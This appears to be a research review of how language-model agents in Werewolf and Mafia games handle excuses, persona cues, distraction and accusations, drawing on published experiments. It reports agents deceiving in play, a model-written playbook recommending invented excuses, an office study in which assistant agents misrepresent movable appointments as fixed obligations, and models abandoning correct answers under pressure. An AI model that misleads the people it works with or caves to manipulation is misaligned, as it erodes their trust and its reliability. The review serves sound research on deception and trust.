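# How language-model agents respond to excuses, distraction and persona cues in multi-party conversational games

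## Excuses, personas and distraction in games played by conversation

Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a social deduction party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion and voting. Since at least 2023, researchers have had large language models play it against one another, partly because it puts a model among speakers who have good reason to lie. Players often talk about one another, but they also talk about themselves, including where they were, what they missed, whom they owe something, and what sort of person they are. An agent can err by believing these personal claims too readily or by holding them against players who meant no harm.

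In an invented game with seven players, Mara spends the first day arguing that Tomas is a wolf and says she will vote for him, but she votes for Ines. The vote ends in a tie, so nobody leaves, and Tomas asks Mara what happened. "Sorry, I was in a meeting," she says. "I only caught half of this and I picked the last name I saw." Jonas says his week has been like that too. Petra, a villager who knows only her own role, has to decide whether Mara's answer makes her more suspicious, less suspicious or neither.

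### How the game works, and how a language model plays it

According to *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018), Dmitry Davidoff designed the game in the 1980s to model a conspiracy of an informed minority within an uninformed majority. The minority, called the wolves, know one another, while players on the village side know only their own roles. At night the wolves secretly agree on someone to eliminate. By day the survivors learn who was eliminated, argue about whom to suspect, and vote a player out. The village side wins by removing every wolf. In most versions, the wolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

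Many versions add special roles. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, used seven players: two werewolves, two ordinary villagers, a seer who learns one player's role each night, a guard who protects one player each night, and a witch with one dose each of antidote and poison. Mara's game has the same cast. Its guard happened to protect the wolves' first target, so all seven are still playing.

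At each turn, a program gives the language model a prompt containing the rules, the agent's secret role and the transcript so far. The model returns a message or a vote, and the program copies any message into the other players' next prompts. In the simplified game of *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), each agent speaks once in each of two rounds and then casts a blind vote. One transcript shows how much a vote can depend on a player's account of herself. Diana says she is the detective and that her investigation has exposed Bob. Bob calls this suspiciously convenient. Alice, the only other survivor, presses Diana to explain herself, remarks on the risk of speaking up so early, and votes against her.

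Designers differ in how much else they put in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the rules and the history visible to their role, with no advice on strategy. Xu and colleagues used an older model that could take in less text. They supplied the fifteen most recent messages, a selection of earlier ones that looked informative, the agent's own summary of the game, and some tips.

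An agent that sees fifteen messages and a summary can have missed something, but it cannot have been in a meeting, because it does nothing outside the game. If Mara is a language model, her excuse is therefore false whichever side she is on, though Petra may not know whether Mara is a person or a program. A model playing a villager may give the same false excuse as a wolf because it talks as human players do. *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022) notes that human deceivers may say true things and honest players may say false ones, so the truth of a single statement is an unreliable guide to a player's role. Petra is trying to work out Mara's role, so whether Mara was in a meeting matters only as far as it helps with that.

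### Four things that are easy to run together

An excuse is a player's claim that inattention, absence or another task explains their silence, error or vote. Mara's meeting is an example. If she had said instead that she had promised Jonas to leave Tomas alone today, that would be a claimed obligation, a statement that a promise or duty to someone else limits what she can do. Players make excuses to get the group to discount something that has already happened, whereas they usually claim obligations to get permission to carry on. An obligation also involves another party who may be able to confirm or deny it, as Jonas could with Mara's promise.

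A persona cue is anything that suggests what kind of person a speaker is, such as a name, a style of speech, a stated occupation or a mood. Mara's excuse incidentally suggests an office job and a full diary. Other cues are deliberate. The Werewolf agent in *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (2024) has ready-made appeals to credibility, in which it claims to have judged numerous tournaments or to be a multiple-time champion, and no other player can check these claims. A persona cue differs from an assigned persona, which is a character description in an agent's own instructions. An assigned persona shapes how the agent behaves, and other players see it only through what the agent says.

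A distractor is text in an agent's input that has no bearing on the task, such as a recipe that someone pastes into the chat. If Petra votes worse after reading it, she has lost track of the conversation, not been persuaded of anything. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) uses "distraction" differently, to mean a speaker's tactic of drawing attention away from themselves. A rambling story about a meeting could work as both an excuse and a distractor, and an experimenter who saw only Petra's bad vote could not tell whether the story had persuaded her or distracted her.

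### Why the excuse costs a liar nothing

Economists call talk like Mara's "cheap talk". *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) takes the term from work by Farrell and Rabin and uses it for communication that is costless and non-binding but can still influence outcomes, even among perfectly rational agents. A wolf can claim to have been in a meeting as easily as a villager who really was in one. The other players can't check Mara's calendar, nothing later in the game will show whether she lied, and the rules don't penalize lying.

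Other claims are riskier. Idziejczak and colleagues ran a text game modelled on *Among Us*, in which players move around a map. In one game, an impostor called Dave says he saw nothing unusual because he was starting the coffee maker in the cafeteria, and two players reply that they saw him there. Dave still loses the vote because he has also accidentally announced that he is the impostor. His alibi holds up, but it could have failed, since other players might have been watching the cafeteria and contradicted him. Claiming a special role is also risky, because the real seer may contradict a false claim and the wolves may kill a player who makes a true one.

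Models can state this reasoning explicitly. *SocialGym* (2026) prints part of a playbook that GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote for itself about games of this type. The model wrote that claiming a high-value role makes the claimant a target. It recommended small, consistent details, such as "why I was quiet", because they are easier to invent than grand fabrications. It also advised giving the same explanation everywhere rather than making up new excuses under pressure. The playbook as a whole was associated with better play, but nothing isolates the effect of this advice. The playbook is therefore evidence that a model can think of the tactic, but not yet that the tactic works.

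As the advice about consistency suggests, an excuse can create a small difficulty later. Mara has to remember her meeting, and if she has another one tomorrow, the group may start keeping track of her excuses. But the first time, a wolf can say whatever an honest player would, so the excuse cannot prove innocence. It may still be evidence if one side uses it more often than the other.

### What a good response would be

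An agent is robust to this kind of talk if it changes its decisions in response to cues that carry information about the hidden roles and ignores cues that don't. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. An agent that ignored everything players said about themselves would never be swayed by empty cues, but it would also lose whatever such talk reveals. Always believing players and always suspecting them both fail, because each fixes the agent's response in advance, regardless of which side tends to say such things.

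A cue is informative when the two sides produce it at different rates, and Bayes' rule turns the difference into a number. Leave Mara's odd vote aside for a moment. Petra faces six other players, two of them wolves, so before anyone speaks the probability that Mara is a wolf is 1/3. Once Mara has made her excuse, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{wolf}\mid\text{excuse})=\frac{P(\text{excuse}\mid\text{wolf})\times\tfrac13}{P(\text{excuse}\mid\text{wolf})\times\tfrac13+P(\text{excuse}\mid\text{villager})\times\tfrac23}$$

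"Villager" here means everyone on the village side. If wolves and villagers make the excuse equally often, the two rates cancel and Petra's suspicion of Mara should stay at 1/3, however common the excuse is. If wolves in Mara's position make it with probability 0.3 and villagers with probability 0.2 (both invented figures), the top of the fraction is 0.1, the bottom is 0.233, and Petra's suspicion of Mara should rise to 0.43. There are still two wolves among the six, so her average suspicion of the other five should fall slightly, to 0.31. If the two invented rates are swapped, her suspicion of Mara should drop to 0.25.

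None of these shifts is large. If Petra already puts Jonas at 0.6, she should keep voting for him, and a researcher who recorded only her vote would see no response to the excuse. Asking an agent how suspicious it is before and after a message, as Yang and colleagues did for accusations, could reveal the shift.

Suppose the vote had already raised the probability that Petra is a wolf from 1/3 to 0.5 (also an invented figure). If wolves and villagers excuse such votes equally often, an excuse should leave the probability at 0.5. When an excuse would explain the vote, a credulous agent mistakenly returns to 1/3, as though the vote had never happened. Mara's excuse would justify such a drop only if villagers caught in the same contradiction offered it twice as often as wolves.

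Petra would be wrong to treat a stray vote as close to a confession, because honest agents also contradict themselves. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) ran 30 Russian-language games with DeepSeek models and privately asked agents after each public message to rank the others by suspicion. They compared 204 votes by agents outside the mafia with these rankings, and 28 of the votes, about one in seven, conflicted with the voter's latest choice of most suspicious player. The comparison with Mara is loose, since she made a public promise and these rankings were private.

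### What is known about the real rates

Guesses about such rates can be wrong even in their direction. *Time to Talk* (2025) notes that in Mafia a player who never speaks can look suspicious, as can one who never stops talking. Ibraheem and colleagues analysed 44 games between people recruited online, in which 3 of the 87 mafia players and 69 of the 334 bystanders said nothing all game. Given those figures and a prior of 1/3, a silent player would have only a 0.08 probability of being mafia.

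Part of the gap probably arises because the games began with a night, and a bystander who died then had no day in which to speak. There could have been 44 such bystanders, one for each game. Without them, 25 of 290 bystanders stayed silent, which gives 0.17. Silence would still suggest innocence, but this result is fragile because only three mafiosi stayed silent.

There is no comparable count for excuses, and existing schemes for labelling game talk make one hard to extract. In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2022) had annotators label 26,647 utterances from people playing social deduction games, using six persuasion strategies. Mara's sentence would fall under "Defense", which includes justifying one's earlier decisions but also rebutting an accusation and defending someone else. Idziejczak and colleagues applied 25 finer categories to 640 games between eight models, all now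 old. Their categories include feigned ignorance, vagueness and self-deprecation (which never appeared), but none covers having been busy or away. The model that did their tagging also agreed only moderately with human annotators.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test how players in a multi-party game respond when another player claims inattention or a competing obligation. Yang and colleagues list defence, questioning and role claims among the topics still to study.

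The closest work studies the agent that gives the excuse. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Alice privately wants to avoid working with Bob, who has harassed her, and her agent has instructions not to reveal private matters. A colleague, George, asks whether she is free for a task at 4pm. Soon afterwards, Bob proposes a meeting at 4pm, his only free slot. Alice's agent can accept George's request and then tell everyone that she is booked.

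GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, presented the movable appointment as a fixed obligation in 8 of 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash each did so in at most 2. In control runs where Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually suggested moving George's appointment instead.

In Petra's terms, the rates differed, so a colleague who heard the excuse had grounds to suspect another reason behind it. A colleague who didn't hear it would have learned much less, since several models with the same motive seldom used it. The commitment was also real, which made it a better excuse than Mara's. This fits the rest of the study. In the main experiment, only 8 of the 41 agents that made false claims had invented something outright, and most of the others started from something true and drew a conclusion that their own information contradicted. But there were ten runs per model in a single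 scenario, and Taraz and colleagues measured who makes excuses, not whether anyone believed them or should have.

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a test of how a language model responds to persona cues in a game. The model acts as game master in a tabletop role-playing game and receives the same attempt to climb a wall either as a plain statement or as a self-declared expert's boast. However, a game master is a referee, with no hidden roles to work out and no stake in who wins.

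Karpov and colleagues have a method that could test excuses directly: they can restart a saved game with a voter's utterance replaced and play on from there. In their own trial, a replacement could change both the wording and the target of the vote, and each was played out only once, so the results cannot separate the effect of what a player said from the effect of how the player voted. A test of excuses would keep Mara's vote fixed and vary only what follows it, which could be the excuse of a meeting, a plain admission of error, or nothing. Each version would need enough repeats to average out the randomness in the models' replies.

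The evidence will remain indirect until someone runs this experiment. Some of it comes from games in which researchers recorded how people treat a quiet player, or how a model's suspicions shift after an accusation. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses counterfactual replays, which reword a message but keep its meaning. Other experiments change players' names, personas or hidden motives, or study appeals to pity and to earlier promises. Evidence on distractors comes mostly from outside games, where it is easier to add irrelevant text to a problem and check whether the answer changes.

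## Silence and excuses in a Mafia chat with human players

Most programs that run Werewolf or Mafia for language models ask the agents to speak one at a time and wait for each answer, so no agent can be late or absent. An agent could still blame a meeting for an odd vote, but it would never need an excuse for saying nothing. Players only need that kind of excuse when they choose for themselves when to talk, as people do in a group chat.

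The agent in *Time to Talk* played Mafia in a chat with human players, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. Anyone could post at any time during the day. In the game whose prompts the paper prints, the first day lasted two minutes, so half a minute of silence was a quarter of the discussion.

### How the agent decides when to speak

The agent uses one language model for two jobs. One call, the scheduler, decides whether to speak now. If so, a second call, the generator, writes the message.

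The scheduler receives the rules, the agent's secret role, the current time and every message so far with the time it appeared. It also receives a short assigned persona, which describes an outgoing player who does not want everyone watching them all the time. Before each call, the program works out the agent's share of the messages and compares it with an equal share, 1/n for n active players. In one worked example with seven active players, the agent has sent two of the nine messages. Its share of 2/9 (about 0.22) is above the equal share of 1/7 (about 0.14), so the program adds an instruction to let the others have their turn. If the agent's share were below 1/7, the program would instead add an instruction to be as talkative as everyone else.

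The scheduler can only output "send" or "wait". After "wait", the program soon runs the scheduler again with the updated chat. After "send", the generator gets the same information and writes one short, casual sentence in the style of the other players. The program then delays the message by about one second per word to imitate typing.

Other players keep posting in the meantime, but the first version of *Time to Talk* explains that these new messages affect neither the agent's decision nor what it writes. The smaller of the two models in the study averaged almost 11 words per message, so it "typed" for about 11 seconds. If eight players each send four messages in a two-minute day, a message appears roughly every four seconds, and the agent's next message will ignore about three of them. Some excuses, unlike Mara's meeting, can therefore be true of a language model. An agent that said "sorry,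 I was typing and missed that" would often be telling the truth, whichever side it was on.

### How people treated the agent

The final study covers 33 games with 93 human players, who played an average of 2.25 games each. The agents sent 275 of the 3,593 messages. Games had 7 to 12 players, with two mafia members in most games and three in the largest. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B in 21 games and on the larger Llama 3.3 70B in the other 12. Both are Meta models that the researchers already considered relatively small in 2025.

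On average, a human player sent 4.23 messages per day of play and the 8B agent sent 4.28. The scheduler's instructions push the agent towards an equal share of messages, which weakens this match as evidence of human-like timing. The 70B agent sent 2.95 messages under the same instructions. The researchers suggest that the stronger model may have stayed quiet strategically. But the agent was also instructed to speak only when it had something meaningful to add, and the larger model may have followed that instruction more closely. The gaps between messages were similar for agents and people, though the agents' varied a little less.

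After each game, the players guessed who the agent had been. They identified the 8B agent 59.6% of the time but the 70B agent only 14.86%, almost exactly the 14.92% expected from random guessing. The 70B agent's messages still averaged 6.57 words, against 3.97 for human messages, and a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly.

After learning which player was the agent, participants rated its timing from 1 to 5. The 8B agent averaged 3.19 and the 70B agent 4.34. Participants also gave the 70B agent much higher scores for relevance and similarity to a human, so its timing score may partly reflect a good overall impression. Those who had failed to identify the agent were probably also less likely to criticize its pauses.

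Both agents won about as often as human players did, as mafia and as bystanders. That comparison could miss a large difference because the larger model played only 12 games, split between the two roles. Players also win as a team, so an agent with poor timing can win because its teammates played well.

The most talkative player of the day was especially likely to be voted out. Talking may not have caused the votes, because accused players have more to answer and so send more messages. The researchers don't break the result down by role, so it is unclear whether the groups were right to distrust talkative players. If talking did attract votes, a quiet player would have had little reason to apologize, since an apology adds another message and draws attention to the silence.

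### Two exchanges about having little to say

Two printed exchanges come close to the subject of excuses. In the first, the agent plays a mafia member called Jackie. About half a minute into the game, after the others have mostly said hello and joked about a player's name, Jackie writes, "i dont know yet what my thoughts are still figuring it out". Two seconds later, Morgan replies, "Jackie still thinking? we just started".

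Jackie explains a lack of opinions that nobody had asked about, and Morgan picks up on the explanation. It is hard to tell whether Morgan is suspicious or teasing. Jackie's remark may not have been a mafia tactic. Ten seconds earlier, Jackie had received instructions from the scheduler to be as talkative as the other players, when there was almost nothing to discuss. A bystander agent with the same instructions could easily have said the same thing.

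In the second exchange, the agent, playing as Peyton, announces that it "might stay low tonight until tomorrow dawn" and then accuses Sutton. Adrian asks whether Peyton is a bot. Ari, Sutton and Logan join in, and Logan tells Peyton to deny it now if it isn't true. Peyton says nothing for 38 seconds after Adrian's question. By then the others are complaining about an earlier vote against an innocent player, and Peyton's next message insults Adrian.

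The researchers take this as a sign that the agent adapts its timing, keeping quiet while people are watching it and striking back once they have moved on. That is possible, but the scheduler might also have waited for another reason, such as an instruction to let others speak. Rerunning the scheduler from the same point without the accusations would help distinguish these explanations.

Ari then asked a useful question in the middle of the pile-on, "but is Peyton mafia?" The agent could receive either role, so even proof that Peyton was a bot would not have shown which side it was on, and seeming artificial was not a good reason to vote against it.

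Neither exchange contains an excuse for being away. However, the public data behind *Time to Talk* include the time of every message, so researchers could look for such excuses and partly check them. If a player claims to have just come back but posted ten seconds ago, the message times contradict the claim. The times cannot test the reason for a real gap, so if Mara had been silent for a minute, they would confirm her silence but not the meeting.

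### Games with no people in them

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, adapted the same design for games played entirely by agents. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o, played 35 games, each with two mafia members. The researchers left out the instructions to talk more or talk less so that the model could choose its own strategy.

The agents chose to talk a lot, sending about 85 messages between them per day of play, against about 23 in the human games used for comparison. Their messages averaged 110 words, while the human ones averaged 6. A group that talks this much would have few noticeable silences to excuse.

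To measure deception, Kao and colleagues removed the players' roles from the daytime transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to name the two mafia members. They treated a wrong answer as a sign of successful deception. The human games were 28 of the 44 that Ibraheem and colleagues had collected. The table gives the number of games in which GPT-4 Turbo correctly named at least one mafia member, calculated from the published percentages.

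| Transcript up to | Agent games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Across all these transcripts, the detector had an average success rate of 52% with agents and 59% with people. It named both mafia members in 8% of the agent transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the agents blend in better than people and so deceive more effectively.

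The figures are too weak to support that. The largest gap, on day 1, could easily arise by chance with so few games, and the order reverses on day 4, when there are even fewer. The study reports no significance test. The human games also had fewer players on average, which makes random guessing slightly more accurate. Adjusting for this shrinks the average gap from about 6 percentage points to 4.

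Even a reliable gap would be hard to interpret. The agents wrote nearly 70 times as many words per game, and the length may have made the detector less accurate. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector did better when given more days of play. But later days also bring more votes and deaths, and this extra evidence could outweigh any harm from the extra text. Mafia agents may also blend in more easily than people do, without being especially good at lying, because ten copies of one model probably write alike whatever their roles.

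The choice of human games matters more for the study of excuses. The researchers dropped 16 of the original 44 games because participants had not voted or had technical problems. That makes sense in a comparison of deception, but players in these games were the most likely to have a genuine excuse. The earlier estimate that silence suggests innocence used all 44 games, so some of the silent players it counted may have lost their connection or stopped paying attention. Their silence would be weak evidence of how mafia members and bystanders choose to behave.

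Agents can also have genuine excuses. In an early version of the game, the prompts used the word "vote" for both the public vote by day and the mafia's choice of victim at night. A mafia agent called Finley reasoned about the night-time choice as if it were the daytime vote and chose Kennedy, partly because Kennedy seemed to copy other players' questions without adding anything. The researchers fixed this by using different words for the two decisions. Finley could truthfully have said afterwards, "I got confused about what we were voting on." If bystander agents make similar mistakes by day, an excuse like Mara's may sometimes describe a real error, even if the meeting is made up.

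The detector's explanations also mention quiet players. In one game it accused River, who was in the mafia, partly because River kept urging the group to look again at its quieter members. The detector interpreted this as an attempt to protect the active mafia. But it also accused Elliot, an innocent player, partly for discussing the same kind of subtle cues. The explanations don't establish that remarks about quiet players affected the detector's guesses, or that they should have.

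### When a late reply looks like a dodge

Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, described a Werewolf agent that works in the opposite order, first generating possible things to say and then deciding whether any of them is worth saying. *Time to Talk* had suggested this approach for future work. They built the agent for AIWolfDial, an international competition for Werewolf agents, which now has a track where agents can speak at any time. Each agent can send at most four messages in a ten-minute day.

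The agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model. After a new message or ten seconds of silence, it produces one quick reaction and three thoughts that are more considered. The model scores each thought from 1 to 5 according to how strongly the agent would be inclined to say it now. The scoring instructions mention relevance, usefulness to the agent's team, and whether the remark would make the agent look suspicious.

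The agent then works out whose turn it is. If somebody has just addressed it, it always replies. If anyone may speak, its best considered thought must score at least 4.0 to be sent. The threshold rises to 4.3 if the group is waiting for another player. When no considered thought qualifies, the agent sometimes sends its quick reaction instead.

With this design, an agent can stay silent because everything it has thought of saying looks risky. Wolves have more to hide than ordinary villagers, so they might stay silent more often, and silence would then be a sign that a player is a wolf. But the instructions also push an agent to speak if that would reduce suspicion of it. Tanaka and colleagues did not compare how often the two sides stayed silent.

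Ten people watched replays of 60 five-player games in Japanese, half of them played by a simpler agent. That agent also replied when addressed, but when anyone could speak, it spoke at random with a probability of 0.3. The viewers rated the new agent's games slightly higher on all six questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For the timing of messages and silences, the new agent's games averaged 3.9 out of 7 and the simpler agent's averaged 3.3. When asked which set of games felt more natural, four viewers chose the simpler agent's, three chose the new agent's and three had no preference.

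The viewers' most common complaint about the new agent was that players ignored direct questions. One viewer wrote that many players did so "even when it was their chance to clear suspicion". The agent was instructed to answer whenever another player addressed it, so ignoring questions was not its strategy. Tanaka and colleagues think it was too slow. It calls the language model five times before it speaks, compared with two for the simpler agent, so the conversation may have moved on by the time its answer is ready.

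Slow software therefore probably caused the apparent evasion. Wolves and villagers ran on the same software, so if it delayed both sides equally, a missed question should not have changed anyone's suspicions. A player would have been right to accept the excuse "Sorry, I was still working out my answer."

In one game, Shion asks George, a wolf, why he thinks another player's claim is false and whom he will vote for. Just 0.2 seconds later, George posts a message asking Mio to explain her reasoning. His agent had written it without seeing Shion's questions, so he was not dodging them, although it looks that way. Mio then asks George for his reasons and his view of Shion. This time the agent correctly recognizes that it should reply, but George only attacks the evidence against him and says nothing about Shion, an omission that the timing of the messages does not excuse.

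A player may also be silent because of the four-message limit. Anyone can check the excuse "I had no messages left" by counting the player's messages. A wolf therefore can't use it as freely as the excuse of being in a meeting, and an observer should give it more weight as an explanation.

None of these three studies gave an excuse to only some players, or measured the other players' suspicion before and after a silence. Tanaka and colleagues also cannot isolate the effect of timing, because their agent differs from the simpler one in both what it says and when. They suggest keeping the dialogue fixed and changing only the timing. To test excuses too, researchers could delay the same reply equally often for wolves and villagers, and add "sorry, I was away" to a random half of the delayed replies. Neither the delay nor the apology would then carry information about a player's role, so any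 overall change in suspicion they caused would be a mistake.

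## Whether models believe the speaker or the accusation in Werewolf

Players make excuses to change what others think of them, and accusations to change what others think of someone else, though an accusation's success may depend on how far the listeners already trust the accuser. Yang and colleagues measured both this trust and the accusation's effect by recording an agent's suspicions just before and just after the accusation.

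### One accusation, rated before and after

The researchers first had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play 200 seven-player games. Each game had two wolves, a seer, three ordinary villagers and a doctor, who does the same job as the guard in Mara's game. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 daytime messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or called them a wolf. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of these messages and agreed with Claude on 144.

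The test takes place after the games end. For each marked message, the researchers pick one or two surviving village-side players at random and show the tested model only what those players could have seen.

In an invented example, Jonas, secretly a wolf, says, "Tomas is a wolf. He has dodged every question today." A model in Petra's position reads the game up to the moment before Jonas speaks, then rates both men from -3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). It gives Jonas -2 and Tomas 0. In a second prompt, the model gets the same history, Jonas's message and its own two ratings, and rates how far the message has shifted its view of each man, again from -3 to +3. It gives -1 for Jonas and +1 for Tomas, so the message has made it less suspicious of Jonas and more suspicious of Tomas, who is a villager.

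Yang and colleagues count an earlier rating of -3 or -2 as trust in the accuser, and +2 or +3 as distrust. Petra's answer therefore goes into the average for trusted wolves. If another model had rated Jonas +2 at the same point, its answer would go into the average for distrusted wolves.

The main test covers 29 open-weight models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. It includes some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

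### Which accusations moved the models

The models had some basis for their trust, because before reading the accusation they rated real wolves as more suspicious than real villagers. The gap was 0.80 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 points for models above 10 billion parameters.

On average, a direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 when the accuser was on the village side and by 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. Softer suspicions raised it by 0.49 and 0.30, respectively. Blunter wording may not explain the difference between direct and softer accusations, since a seer who has just identified a wolf has both better evidence and more reason to be blunt. After a direct accusation, suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51 for village-side players and 0.34 for wolves.

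"No change" was the most common answer in every size group and made up 42% of answers from the largest models, so an average change of about one point does not mean that most observers moved by one point.

The next table shows how suspicion of the target changed depending on whether the observer had trusted the accuser. It includes both soft suspicions and direct accusations.

| Observers | Trusted villager | Trusted wolf | Distrusted villager | Distrusted wolf |
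|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, up to 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Open models, 30 billion or more | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | -0.12 |
| All 40 open configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.81 | -0.46 | -0.62 |

Once an open model trusted the accuser, the accuser's real side made almost no difference, and it mattered little whether the accusation was true. Trusted wolves raised suspicion by 0.89 when they named their own partner and by 0.97 when they named an innocent player.

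Model size mattered more when the observer distrusted the accuser. After a distrusted wolf accused someone, the smallest models became more suspicious of the target and reduced their suspicion of the wolf by 0.56, so a wolf under suspicion could help himself just by making an accusation. The largest open models became slightly less suspicious of the target and raised their suspicion of the wolf by 0.47.

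A preliminary test in an appendix covered closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models were better at telling wolves from villagers before an accusation, with a gap of 2.01 points, and they suspected the target less after an accusation from a player they distrusted. When they had rated the accuser near the middle of the scale, their suspicion of the target rose by 0.35 if the accuser was a villager but only 0.05 if the accuser was a wolf. Something in the message or the earlier game apparently helped them tell these accusers apart, although they still followed accusations from wolves they trusted.

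### When it is reasonable to follow a trusted speaker

Petra's first mistake in the invented example was to trust Jonas, whose role she cannot see. If she trusts a wolf and a villager equally and their accusations are equally convincing, she should respond to both in the same way. The similar figures of 0.94 and 0.96 therefore don't prove that the models handle accusations badly.

How much weight her trust deserves depends on how often each side's accusations are right. Yang and colleagues report average shifts for true and false accusations separately, and working backwards from those averages gives rough rates. Village-side accusers named a real wolf about two times in three, while wolves named their partner about one time in ten. If Petra thinks there is a 10% chance that Jonas is a wolf, the probability that his accusation is right is

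$$0.9\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{10}\approx 0.61$$

Before anyone spoke, the probability that Tomas was a wolf was 1/3, so Petra should now suspect him much more. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that Jonas is a wolf, the probability for Tomas is 21%, and she should suspect him less than she did at the start. The accusation stops counting against Tomas when Petra's suspicion of Jonas reaches about 60%. This sketch assumes that both sides accuse equally often and that Petra knows nothing else about Tomas. Even so, it supports the direction of the closed models' responses and suggests that the smallest models were wrong to follow accusers they strongly suspected.

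The two-in-three figure probably overstates how much Petra learns from an ordinary villager's accusation. It includes accusations by seers, who may have checked the target's role. An ordinary villager has only the discussion to go on, and Petra has read that too. If she has already counted Tomas's evasive answers against him, she should not count them again because Jonas repeats them. The benchmark's ratings cannot separate informed accusers from uninformed ones, because they record which side the observer thinks a player is on but not how much that player is likely to know.

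An accusation should also affect how far Petra trusts Jonas. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes Bayesian models in which a source's reliability determines how much a message counts, while an implausible message makes the source seem less reliable. If Petra were the seer and had already found Tomas innocent, Jonas's accusation of Tomas should make her trust Jonas less. *Knowledge through social networks* describes a simpler approach, assuming that an unknown source is right somewhat more often than wrong, say 66% of the time. That makes sense in ordinary conversation, but not for an accuser who is probably one of the two players trying to mislead everyone.

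### Caution or better judgement

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for monitoring a speaker's reliability and motives, which is different from general caution. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that a Bayesian model best describes how people exercise this vigilance.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models outside games to measure how well they told correct challenges from mistaken ones. After a model answered questions, a simulated user pushed for the right answer where the model was wrong and for a wrong answer where it was right. The score was calculated from how often the model gave in to each kind of challenge. A model that gave in to 80% of correct challenges and 25% of mistaken ones would score about 1.5, while equal rates would score zero.

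GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, two recent OpenAI models, scored between 1.5 and 1.8. Llama 3.3 70B, which is also in the Werewolf benchmark, gave in to pressure at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Citing a textbook the model could not consult made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made four of them worse at telling correction from manipulation, even though the textbooks cited for correct answers were real and those for wrong answers were invented.

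In the table, the closed models moved less than the largest open ones, even after accusations by players they trusted, which may reflect caution. The gap between their responses to trusted and distrusted wolves was also larger, at 1.43 points compared with 1.12. Caution alone would not normally widen that gap, so the closed models probably also relied more on what they believed about the accuser.

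### How far to trust the ratings

Yang and colleagues warn that showing a model its earlier rating may anchor its second answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it change its answer. The model switched 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied the same kind of bias across 19 models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

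Reminding a model of its earlier ratings could distort the Werewolf results in either direction. It might be reluctant to suspect Tomas if reminded that it rated him 0, or follow Jonas more readily if reminded that it trusts him. Even with the ratings hidden, a model might not change its views by a sensible amount. In the latitude test, when Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify if the advice contradicted that answer, but by nearly the right amount if the advice agreed.

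The benchmark also lacks a comparison with messages that accuse nobody. Asking a model how its view has changed may itself lead it to report a change, especially if the model is small. Replacing Jonas's accusation with a remark about the weather would show how much of the shift comes from the question.

Small and large models are also hard to compare because they distrust different speakers, so they are not responding to the same set of messages. Larger models are better at spotting wolves, and their distrust may rest on stronger evidence. The drop from 0.30 to -0.12 could therefore reflect better-founded distrust as well as better use of it. Giving every model the same evidence against the accuser would help separate the two.

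The results also come from a single game. Werewolf players accuse one another constantly, and Yang and colleagues note that this may make models look more credulous than they would in other settings, such as a negotiation. Six of the seven models that played the original games were also tested as observers, although the paper describes the two groups as distinct. Some observers therefore read accusations written by the same model, which they may have found unusually persuasive.

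Finally, a model may suspect a player without voting against them. Basta and colleagues also had their models act as customer-support agents that could change an account only after verifying the user. GPT-6 Luna sometimes abandoned correct answers under pressure, but it never changed an account without verification. Werewolf voters have no comparable rule, so their suspicions may affect their actions more, but the benchmark does not measure this.

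### Asking whether a statement is deceptive

The games in *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) have eight players, including two wolves, a seer and a doctor. Speakers privately label each of their statements as honest or deceptive. The other agents guess which it is and give the statement a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

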